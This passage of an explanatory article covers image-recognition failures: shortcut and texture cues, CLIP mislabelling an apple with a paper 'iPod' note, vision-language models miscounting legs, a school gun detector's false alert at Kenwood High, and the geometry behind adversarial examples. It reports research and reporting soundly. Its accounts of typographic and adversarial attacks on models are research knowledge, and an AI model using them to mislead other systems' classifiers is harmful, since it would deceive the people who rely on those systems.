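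Larger models were not consistently more robust. The group counted how many of the 133 settings reduced a model's accuracy on MMBench by more than a tenth of its original level. In the InternVL3.5 family, the share was 9.8% for the model with 4 billion parameters, 8.3% for the one with 8 billion and 9.0% for the one with 14 billion. It was 3.8% for both the smallest and largest Qwen3-VL models, but this is weak evidence about the effect of size because the largest uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for any one input.

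The two audits and the 2019 results suggest that more training data and better designs have reduced errors on hard but ordinary photographs, while errors caused by changes of orientation and fine spatial detail have persisted in models of very different sizes. Neither audit included the leading commercial models of 2026, which may behave differently. The audits also didn't repeat the ObjectNet test or the random poses, so their figures don't measure how much of the original 40-to-45-point fall, or of the 97% failure rate, remains.

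## Wrong cues, from the cat labelled an elephant to the apple labelled an iPod

A network may also choose the wrong label because one part of a picture fits that label well. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, gave ResNet-50 a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. People still recognised a cat, but ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence. Its next choices were "indri" (a kind of lemur) and "black swan". The other 997 labels, which include several kinds of cat, shared about 0.1%.

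The surroundings were the misleading cue when sheep were reported in empty fields, whereas in the picture of a cat with elephant skin the cue is on the object itself. Geirhos and colleagues made such pictures to test the usual view that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognise objects by their shapes. They hypothesised that CNNs instead depend mainly on texture, meaning surface patterns such as fur or wrinkled skin.

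### One object's shape with another's texture

The group started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. They also collected 48 pictures of textures. Animal textures were usually patches of skin or fur, and textures for manufactured objects were often many copies side by side, such as rows of bottles. They kept only pictures that all four test networks labelled correctly.

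They then combined the two sets by style transfer, a technique that adjusts a picture's pixels until it has the layout of one image and the fine patterns of another. This produced 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture could match different labels.

People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited how much further the brain could process it. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right answer. The researchers calculated shape bias as

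shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose someone looks at 100 pictures and names the shape in 48, the texture in 12 and something else in 40. The shape bias is 48/60, or 80%, because the 40 other answers don't count. A high shape bias therefore does not mean high accuracy. Many of the combined pictures were hard for both people and networks.

| Viewer | Shape bias |
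|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Networks also did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture. But those pictures look very different from the photographs the networks learned from, so unfamiliarity could explain the result. The combined pictures are closer to photographs, which makes them a better test.

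### Labels from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how far a network can get without any information about an object's overall shape. They modified ResNet-50 so that it processes small square patches of the picture separately. For each patch p, their network, BagNet, calculates a number e_i(p) that measures how strongly the patch suggests label i. The score of the label is the average over all N patches:

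f_i(x) = (1/N) Σ_p e_i(p)

If a network labels an image by averaging the evidence from its patches, shuffling the patches would leave the label unchanged, because an average doesn't depend on order. An image of five separate wheels would count as stronger evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a complete bicycle with two.

BagNet ranked the correct label among its top five for 80.5% of ImageNet test images when it used patches of 17 by 17 pixels, each about 0.6% of the picture. This is about as accurate as the 2012 network of Krizhevsky and colleagues. Patches of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the picture, raised the figure to 87.6%. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 92.9%.

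This accuracy shows that small fragments contain enough information to label most ImageNet photographs, regardless of how the fragments are arranged. But ordinary networks may not rely on fragments alone, since they could also learn how parts fit together.

Brendel and Bethge therefore looked for signs of the same strategy in ordinary networks. They scrambled photographs, destroying the overall shapes but keeping the local patterns. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognise. The scrambling method doesn't work for newer designs such as ResNet, so this test can't show whether they behave the same way.

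In another test, which works on more network designs, the researchers covered several separate parts of a picture, first one at a time and then all together. In BagNet, the combined effect on a label's score equals the sum of the separate effects, provided the parts are far enough apart. This was almost true of VGG-16 for parts more than 30 pixels apart. It was less true of deeper and more accurate networks, which suggests that they make more use of how distant parts fit together.

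### Why training rewards shortcuts

BagNet makes it easy to find the patches that led to a label. The patches for the tench, a large freshwater fish, often showed human fingers against a green background, because many of the training photographs show someone holding up a catch. The fingers are a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but does not make it correct. Patches of printed text suggested "book jacket", and both BagNet and VGG-16 gave that label to a picture of a miniskirt that contained prominent letters.

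Training rewards shortcuts because the loss depends only on the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Suppose that half the pictures in a training set show tench, and that fingers appear in 90% of the tench pictures and 1% of the others. A network that responds only to fingers would label 94.5% of the pictures correctly. Its average loss could fall to about 0.19, compared with 0.69 for a network that always assigns each label a probability of 50%. As with the sheep in fields, test pictures gathered in the same way would not reveal the problem, but the network would usually mislabel a tench photographed underwater.

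A successful shortcut also slows the learning of better cues. If the correct label has probability p, raising its score lowers the loss at a rate of

1 − p.

The rate is 0.5 when the network is guessing between two labels, but only 0.01 once fingers raise the probability of "tench" to 99%. The tench pictures with fingers then have little further effect on the weights, so the network must learn what the fish looks like mainly from the 10% without fingers.

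If texture bias arises in the same way, training on pictures with misleading textures should reduce it. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by giving every ImageNet picture the style of a randomly chosen painting. Each picture kept its layout, but its texture no longer helped to predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on the original ones.

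They also trained BagNets on both collections to check whether small patches were enough to classify the repainted pictures. The table shows how often the correct label was among the top five when training and test images came from the same collection.

| Network | Ordinary ImageNet | Repainted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9 by 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet, 17 by 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
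| BagNet, 33 by 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |

The smallest patches are nearly useless once textures stop predicting labels, while the full network loses much less accuracy. So ordinary networks can learn larger shapes, but classifying ImageNet images hardly requires it.

The network trained only on repainted pictures gave the correct top label for 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both collections, with a last stage on ordinary photographs, raised this to 76.7%. The network trained on repainted pictures was more accurate than the standard one on almost every kind of distorted image, though not on blurred ones.

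The popular story of an army network that learned to tell sunny from cloudy weather instead of detecting tanks is probably a legend. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects contradictory versions dating back to 1992. In some, the network detected the weather, and in others, the angle of the shadows or the way someone had developed the film. The story probably began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. Another well-known example, a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, did exist, but its makers trained it badly on purpose to see whether people would notice.

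### Whether the networks were biased towards texture

Later networks have come much closer to people on the test with conflicting shapes and textures. ViT-22B, a transformer with 22 billion adjustable numbers, reached a shape bias of 87%, compared with 96% for people. It differs from ResNet-50 in its design, size and training images, so this result alone can't show which of these increased the shape bias.

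Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the test gave a misleading picture of the older networks too. They have three objections to its design:

- The "textures" also contained colours and pieces of outline, so a texture answer may not have been a response to texture.
- Style transfer spread the texture over the whole picture, including the background. A network that adds up local evidence therefore received far more evidence for the texture's label than for the shape's.
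- People answered by clicking on icons that showed each object's outline, which may have nudged them towards shape.

A network can prefer texture without depending on it. It may follow texture when texture and shape conflict, yet still label an object correctly when the texture is removed.

Instead of setting cues against each other, Burgert and colleagues removed one at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an animal's head. A filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges reduced texture, and turning the picture grey removed colour. Their measure is

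relative accuracy = accuracy on altered pictures / accuracy on originals

The experiment used 800 pictures in 16 categories. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from written names instead of icons.

| Viewer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
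| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional design | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP, transformer version | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

ResNet-50 kept about four fifths of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed from the images, but little more than a quarter when local shapes were disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the original networks depended mainly on local shape. Modern training greatly reduced this dependence in ResNet-50, so it isn't a fixed property of the network's design. But modern training didn't help every network. EfficientNet, another convolutional network, kept only 24.0% of its accuracy when local shapes were disrupted.

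The comparison between shape and texture is slightly uneven because the alterations differ in strength. By the group's own measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Part of the larger fall for local shape may be due to the stronger alteration. Shuffling also creates new edges between the pieces, which could themselves mislead a network.

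The table also supports part of the 2018 claim. When the filter reduced texture, ResNet-50 with basic training lost 20.5% of its accuracy and people lost 2.1%. The network therefore depended on texture much more than people did, even if it depended still more on local shape.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to distinguish texture from local shape. Geirhos and colleagues counted rows of bottles as a texture, although each bottle has a shape. A BagNet patch of 33 by 33 pixels can contain a beak or an eye as well as feathers or fur. Both groups found that older networks depended on small patterns more than people do, and that training networks differently changes this. The 2025 evidence counts against calling all those patterns "texture" and against treating the bias as built into convolutional networks.

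Which cues are useful also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 depended more on colour when trained on medical images and more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images. Texture is a sensible cue in aerial and satellite images because fields and residential areas differ mainly in their surface patterns. Burgert and colleagues also cite earlier work in which neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicted how well a network handles new kinds of image.

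### A paper label on an apple

In the table, CLIP comes closest to people, but its training with captions led to a different kind of error. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI studied what individual units in CLIP respond to and found that written words could change its labels. When they taped a piece of paper reading "iPod" to an apple, CLIP labelled the apple "iPod". According to Gizmodo, it was more confident in this label than in the correct one for the bare apple.

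Another example in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* is a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written across it eight times. CLIP gave "iPod" 95.5% confidence and "meerkat" 0.2%.

OpenAI attributes these errors to what it calls multimodal neurons, units that respond to the same idea in both words and pictures. One unit responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and rows of dollar signs. Adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog raises that unit's output, and CLIP may then label the dog "piggy bank". The later layers receive much the same signal from the writing as from the object.

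Reading text in images helps CLIP because it is trained to match pictures to captions. If a photograph of a shop front has the caption "a bakery in Paris", the word "bakery" above the door helps CLIP match the two. Text on a packet or a sign usually describes what is there, but it becomes a misleading cue when someone writes the name of one object on another.

The choice of descriptions also contributes to these errors. If CLIP can choose only between "an apple" and "an iPod", it has no description for an apple with a written label on it. Users later found that better-worded descriptions greatly reduced these errors. This suggests that CLIP detects both the fruit and the writing, and that it misclassifies the image partly because it has to choose between them.

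*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* reports that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, such as ships and cars, rather than a single concept. It also describes pictures generated to exploit this overlap, which CLIP mislabelled because they contained an object that shared a unit with the wrong label. Such units can therefore cause errors even when there is no writing in the picture.

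### A dog with five legs

Vision-language models that answer questions can also make errors because they have learned what is usually true. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed the number of parts in pictures of familiar things and asked models to count them. They used an image generator to add a leg to 91 animals, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. People checked every picture and kept only those in which the legs were clear. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

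The group tested five leading models of early 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures. The table gives their average accuracy on the altered ones.

| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Legs of animals | 2.1% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3% |
| Parts of car and shoe logos | 6.1% |
| Stars and stripes on flags | 9.3% |
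| Marks in one odd cell of a patterned grid | 22.4% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% |
| Average of the seven tasks | 17.05% |

The average flatters the models. The illusion questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score 50%. Without them the average is about 11%.

On the animals, 94% of the wrong answers gave the usual number of legs. Average accuracy over all seven tasks was 17.05%. Removing the background or making it unfamiliar raised this to 38.14%, while writing the subject's name above the picture, such as "Adidas" over an altered logo, lowered it to 12.56%. Words in a picture can therefore reinforce a model's expectation as well as lead it to misidentify an object.

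Vo and colleagues found that telling the models to double-check their answers raised average accuracy by only 2.70 percentage points, to 19.75%. Telling them to answer only from what was visible raised it less, to 18.92%. On some of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as the models wrote more reasoning, then fell as the reasoning grew longer still.

A stronger hint helped GPT-4.1 much more than o4-mini. The researchers showed both models labelled examples of animals with normal and abnormal numbers of legs, and warned that the next animal was unusual. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the animals rose from 9.5% to 60.8%, while o4-mini's rose from 0.2% to 8.3%. In some answers, o4-mini questioned whether the examples were labelled correctly.

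Vo and colleagues tested whether information about the extra leg was lost before it reached the language part of LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small model whose inner workings are public. They trained a simple classifier to tell four-legged from five-legged animals using only the numbers produced by the model's vision part. The classifier was right 95.3% of the time. The complete model was right 49.7% of the time, no better than chance, and answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. The group concludes that the language part overrides what the vision part detects.

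This is good evidence that the vision part registers something about the change, but the comparison favours the simple classifier, which had 5,598 training pictures for this one question. The image generator also added the fifth leg by editing a picture, so the classifier may have partly learned to detect traces of editing, which would itself be a shortcut. The complete model was only 65.5% accurate at telling four plain rectangles from five, so expectation can't explain all of its errors.

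Relying on expectation can be a sensible policy when abnormal cases are rare. Suppose that one animal in 10,000 has a fifth leg, and that the visual evidence indicates the right number 95% of the time. If it indicates five legs, the probability that the animal really has five is

(0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.2%.

"Four" would still be the best answer. If half of the animals had a fifth leg, the same evidence would make the probability 95%, which may be why GPT-4.1 improved so much after the warning. But the errors are still not excusable, because the legs were clear and a closer look should have been enough to count them correctly. People could count them almost perfectly after two seconds.

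Among the newest models that Vo and colleagues tested, GPT-5 averaged 30.7% over the seven tasks, better than the original five models, but only 4.8% on the animals. Grok-4 averaged 17.7%. Two much smaller models with special training in counting averaged about 36%, so part of the weakness seems to come from how developers train general models.

Research on the problem continued with *CounterCount* (May 2026), which examined how prior knowledge biases how vision-language models count an object's parts. GPT-5 and Grok-4 date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the leading models of October 2026. Repeating the test would also require new pictures, because the originals are public and newer models may have been trained on them.

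## The crisp packet flagged as a gun by a school's cameras

On 20 October 2025, police officers with guns drawn handcuffed four teenagers outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, because software had labelled a packet of Doritos in one boy's hand as a gun. The wrong label passed through a chain of people, and the officers came even though some of those people had caught the mistake.

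### From the alert to the police

The software comes from Omnilert, a Virginia company, and searches pictures from a school's existing security cameras for objects that look like firearms. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains how the district uses it. Trained safety staff in a central office review each alert and call the police if they validate it. If they cancel it, nothing more should happen. Principals and other staff receive the same alerts, but only for information.

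The times below come from the district, except for the dispatch at 7:21, which comes from the students' later lawsuit.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software's alert goes out for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
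| 7:21 | Police send officers to the school |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The safety staff had therefore cancelled the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* puts the cancellation after the police search, but the district, Omnilert and the students' lawyers all say it came within about two minutes of the alert.

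### What the software got wrong

People who have examined the picture disagree about what looked like a gun. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting on the packet and other problems with the image. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated after receiving complaints and concluded that the software had responded to the position and angle of the student's hand, not to the packet. According to The Baltimore Banner, the investigators described an unidentified item that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, near his hip or pocket. The student, 16-year-old Taki Allen, said he had been holding the packet with "two hands and one finger out" (Tom's Hardware, *Cops alerted by AI gun detection system arrest high school student*, 2025).

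These accounts may all be partly right, because a detector scores a whole region of a picture, and the hand and the packet were in the same region. The blacking-out test that Rosenfeld and colleagues used on the cat labelled "zebra" could settle the question if someone covered first the packet and then the hand.

The alert carried a confidence of 90%, according to the lawsuit as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the district's alerts had required a call to the police, so 90% can't be the chance that the object was a gun unless nearly all the other alerts had much lower confidence.

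The Kenwood error also differs from calling a panda a gibbon, because some people made it too. Omnilert's own reviewers approved the picture and forwarded it within seconds, and the company said that the object closely resembled a gun. The officers who showed Allen the picture told him the same. The district's reviewers, however, recognised a packet of crisps. The picture was evidently ambiguous enough to mislead a person in a hurry, which makes the software's mistake easier to understand than most errors that researchers have produced in laboratories.

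### How a cancelled alert reached the police

Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused to enlarge the image. The inspector general noted that someone zooming in on a phone screen could easily overlook the text message saying the alert had been cancelled. The principal told investigators that she noticed it only after speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

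The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, however, says in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* that the principal overrode the cancellation, which would imply that she knew about it. He also asks whether she had the authority to override it. The inspector general's version relies partly on the principal's statement, so a court may want the phone records.

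The district said it had trained principals in person before switching the software on, but it had no attendance logs, and the inspector general could not confirm the claim. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a second-hand summary of reporting by Ars Technica, adds that the principal had received no Omnilert training and that her message said the object "might not" be a weapon. If so, her doubt did not reach the first officer, who arrived expecting a person with a weapon. The lawsuit also alleges that the responding officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns.

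Cancelling an alert in the software does not recall an officer who is already on the way. The inspector general warned that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved, WMAR-2 News reported. The inspector general's office recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train school leaders and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators in November 2025.

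### The lawsuit and the replies

Allen and the three friends who were with him sued Omnilert, the county, its Board of Education and individual school and police officials on 17 November 2026. According to the *Omnilert* page of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, they allege that police stopped and searched them unlawfully, that the schools lacked adequate procedures and that Omnilert was negligent. No court has ruled on these claims.

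Besides damages, the students want a court order stopping the district from using the software until it has adequate procedures for checking alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. None of those measures would make the software more accurate. In *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, Len Kamdang, another of the students' lawyers, told Kelleher that the case was about people who had let AI "substitute for their judgment".

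The district and the police declined to comment on the lawsuit. In 2025 Myriam Rodgers, then the superintendent, said that the program had done what it was supposed to do, which was to alert people so that they could take a look. Omnilert also said that year that its system had "operated as designed". In its more apologetic reply to the lawsuit, the company says that the students' experience should not have happened and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". It adds that its system deliberately forwards anything that could be a firearm because missing a real one is the worst outcome.

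Omnilert reasonably argues that the police came because of what people did after the cancellation, but its own staff had approved the picture. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* also quotes an older claim by the company that its software reduces false alarms by distinguishing guns from harmless objects such as phones and hand tools. In *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*, Eberhart (2026) asks whether a company that sells gun detection is legally responsible for a false alarm.

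### Why almost every alert is false

The software has sent thousands of alerts since 2023. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports the lawsuit's claim that more than 99% of them were false positives, meaning there was nothing to detect. The Baltimore Banner reports a slightly different finding from the inspector general, that fewer than 1% required the police. An alert about an officer's own gun would be correct but would not require a police response, so the share of false positives could be a little below 99%.

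Even so, a figure near 99% doesn't mean that the software usually gets pictures wrong. It follows mostly from the base rate, which is how common guns are among everything the cameras record. The district says that the software uses over 7,000 cameras. Suppose that each supplies one picture a second for ten hours a day:

7,000 × 3,600 × 10 = 252 million pictures a day.

Over a school year of 180 days, that makes about 45 billion pictures. If the software raises a false alarm once in every 100 million pictures, it will produce about 450 false alarms a year. If two real guns also appear that year and it detects both, the share of false alerts is

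454 / (454 + 2) ≈ 99.6%.

Apart from the number of cameras, these figures are invented, but they show how accurate such software would have to be.

| One false alarm per | False alarms a year | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million pictures | 4,536 | 99.96% |
| 100 million pictures | 454 | 99.6% |
| 1 billion pictures | 45 | 96% |
| 10 billion pictures | 4.5 | 69% |

A network with 99% test accuracy makes one error in a hundred pictures, and no ordinary test set is large enough to measure one error in ten billion. The calculation treats every picture as a separate chance to fail, but someone who holds an umbrella for a minute appears in 60 nearly identical pictures, so false alarms come in clusters. A sensible program would combine each cluster into one alert.

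Engel says the county has 12 false alarms a day. The figure comes from an advocate, but it is consistent with the thousands of alerts the inspector general reported. With 7,000 to 9,500 cameras (the higher number is the inspector general's), each camera would give a false alarm about once every two years on average. A school that tried the software on a single camera for a month would probably see no false alarms.

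Omnilert could reduce false alarms by requiring a higher confidence before it sends an alert, but its software would then miss more guns. The district can't easily learn from daily use how many guns the software misses. If two guns a year came into view of the cameras, software that detects 95% of guns would find both in about 90% of years, and software that detects only 60% would still find both in 36%. To tell which it had, the district would need many years of use, or staged tests with replica guns in the places and lighting where the cameras operate.

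### What human review adds

Human reviewers can remove most false alarms before they do any harm. Suppose reviewers approve the alerts for both real guns and wrongly approve only one in a hundred of the 454 false alarms. Four or five false alarms would get through, and about 31% of approved alerts would be real, compared with 0.4% without review. Even with this improvement, armed police would still respond to more false alarms than guns.

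Reviewers may do worse than that. In this example only one alert in 228 shows a gun, so a reviewer who cancels every alert without looking is nearly always right. The Lawyers' Committee warns of the opposite mistake, a tendency to trust an automated alert even when the evidence contradicts it. Reviewers looking at the same blurred picture may also misread it in the same way, so a second reviewer adds less protection than a calculation that assumes independent errors suggests.

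In December 2025, software from ZeroEyes, a competitor of Omnilert, flagged a student carrying a clarinet at a Florida middle school. Like Omnilert, ZeroEyes has people check each picture before it sends an alert, and the reviewers approved this one. The school went into lockdown and police searched for a gunman. The company defended the decision, saying the student appeared to be holding the instrument like a rifle. Better communication would have kept the police away at Kenwood, but not in Florida, where the reviewers had agreed with the software.

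Baltimore County has had another such alarm at Parkville High School. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1267*, officers searched the building and staff moved students to a supervised area, but nobody found a weapon.

### The handgun that the cameras missed

Omnilert's software was also running at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, when a student shot and killed another student and then himself. The software raised no alarm about his handgun. The school district said this was because no camera running the software had a clear enough view of the gun.

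Landymore's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* reports that Antonyous Henin, who survived with a bullet graze, has sued Omnilert and System Integrations, the company that installed and maintained the equipment. If the district's explanation is right, the classifier made no error, because it never received a picture in which it could have recognised the gun. Human review couldn't have helped, because reviewers look only at pictures that the software has flagged.

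The cameras would also miss a handgun in a bag or under a jacket. A metal detector can find a hidden gun, but only where people walk through it, while cameras can cover a car park or a playing field. Test accuracy on clear photographs of guns is little help in deciding which would protect a school better.

### Race and the missing gorilla label

Allen and his friends are Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, suspects that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software analyzes a moving object and not a person's race or gender.

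That reassurance is weaker than it sounds, because a classifier can make more mistakes about one group without receiving any information about race, for example if it handles dark skin badly in poor light. A better test would be to compare false alarm rates for students of different races under similar lighting. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. That question is about a person's decision, so it can't be settled by findings about the software.

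Google Photos, an app that sorts and labels its users' pictures, made a similar error in 2015. The software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had put photographs of him and a friend, who are both Black, in an album labelled "gorillas". Google apologised and removed the label. Two former employees later told The New York Times that the company had trained the system on too few photographs of Black people. If they are right, this was another case of distribution shift.

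Removing the label stopped the insult but did not improve the network. In 2018 Tom Simonite of Wired tested the app with tens of thousands of animal photographs. It found many other species, but searches for "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing. When Nico Grant and Kashmir Hill of The New York Times repeated the test in May 2023, the app still could not find gorillas. Apple's photo app also failed to find most primates. Google told the reporters that the benefit of the label did not outweigh the risk of harm.

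The company has since added a search based on its newer Gemini models, so the 2023 result may not describe the app in 2026. Leaving the label out was probably sensible for a photo album, where failing to find a gorilla does very little harm. A gun detector can't avoid its worst mistakes this way, because it would be useless without the label "gun".

### The reliability of the whole system

How often the police respond to a false alarm depends on the people and messages around the classifier as well as on the classifier. Let F be the number of false alarms a year, r the chance that reviewers approve one, and c the chance that police come after reviewers have cancelled it. The expected number of mistaken police responses is then

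F × r + F × (1 − r) × c.

The clarinet case falls under the first term and the Kenwood case under the second. With 454 false alarms and r at 1%, the first term is about 4.5 a year. For the second, if each of 15 recipients has a 1 in 10,000 chance of overlooking a cancellation and calling the police, c is about 0.15%, and cancelled alerts alone would bring police to a school about twice in three years. Limiting alerts to five recipients would reduce this to about once in four or five years, without any change to the software. The inspector general's concern about the number of recipients therefore makes sense, although fewer people would also be available to act on a real alert.

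Detecting a real gun in time is a different calculation, because every step has to work. If v is the chance that a camera has a clear view of the gun, d the chance that the classifier then recognises it, and h the chance that people respond correctly, the chance of success is

v × d × h.

Suppose that the cameras have a clear view of a gun half of the time and that the other two steps each work 95% of the time. The system would then detect about 45% of guns, even though its classifier recognises 95% of those in clear view. A perfect classifier would raise the figure only to 47.5%, whereas having a clear view 60% of the time would raise it to about 54%. In Nashville, according to the school district, the cameras had no clear view of the gun.

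## Why a wrong label lies close to almost every image

Paiton and colleagues found that a very small change to any photograph they tested could make an ordinary CIFAR-10 network mislabel it. Some explanations start from the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, and others from what a network learns from its training images.

### What errors in random noise imply

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, traced the nearby wrong labels to networks' much less surprising tendency to mislabel some noisy pictures. Their noise adds a separate random number to each colour value. The numbers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, which is their typical size.

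Suppose that the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at a straight-line distance d. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary can carry the image across it. That part is a single random number of typical size σ, however many values the image has. A number from a bell curve exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. So if the noise causes an error in 1% of noisy copies, the boundary must be at a distance of

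d = 2.33σ.

The noise as a whole is much longer. It consists of n random numbers of typical size σ, so its straight-line length is about σ√n. The table compares the two distances for σ = 0.1.

| Values in the image | Typical length of the noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 5.54 | 0.23 |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 38.8 | 0.23 |

If a network mislabels one in a hundred noisy copies of an image with 150,528 values, that implies another error about 167 times closer to the original than those copies. Even if it mislabeled only one copy in a million, the boundary with a wrong label would be 4.75σ away, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each value, which is only about twice as far.

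Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the strength of noise that gave a 1% error rate, and searched for the nearest error by following the gradient. Most results were close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network differed most from the prediction, with errors further away than predicted.

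One example was a photograph of a panda. With noise of σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". If the boundary with that label were flat, it would be 0.246 from the photograph, and the search found an image with the label at 0.189. It also found an image labelled "indri" at only 0.024, so an estimate based on one wrong label can miss a much closer boundary with another.

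A second argument makes no assumption about the shape of the boundary. Let μ be the share of noisy images that the network mislabels, and suppose it is below one half. The median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is then at most

−σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the curve below it, such as −2.33 for 1%. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how fast a region must grow when one adds every point within a given distance of it. A flat boundary reaches the limit exactly, and no other shape can keep the errors further away. With σ = 0.1, a network could keep the median distance above 0.5 only by mislabelling fewer than about one noisy image in 3.5 million.

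However, this theorem covers images that are already noisy, while attackers usually start from clean photographs. The digit network that Mądry and colleagues trained on altered images resists small changes to clean digits, but it is no more accurate than an ordinary network on noisy ones.

If errors in noise and adversarial examples have the same source, a defence that works against one should usually help against the other. Adversarial training did reduce errors in noise, but several published defences that only masked the gradient did not. Getting close to zero errors is still hard. A network trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images labelled 99.9% of its training images correctly but only 77.5% of new noisy ones. Adversarial training also does not help with every kind of damage, and it lowered accuracy on pictures with very weak contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%.

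### Theorems about spheres, generated images and cubes

The problem of the two spheres, in which a perfect test score hid a misplaced boundary, comes from Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. They used it to prove a limit like the one for noise. Every position on each sphere is equally likely. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, which has a radius of 1, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest mislabelled one is at most roughly

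Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n.

The limit holds for every classifier, wherever its errors lie. The errors are furthest from the other points when they form a single round cap, like the ice around a pole. In many dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so even a cap that covers 1% of the surface extends nearly to the equator.

In 500 dimensions, if a network has an error rate of 1%, the average distance to the nearest error is at most 0.10. Doubling this distance would require an error rate below two in a million. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained came close to the limit. One of them made no errors on 20 million random points, yet a search found errors at an average distance of 0.18. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors.

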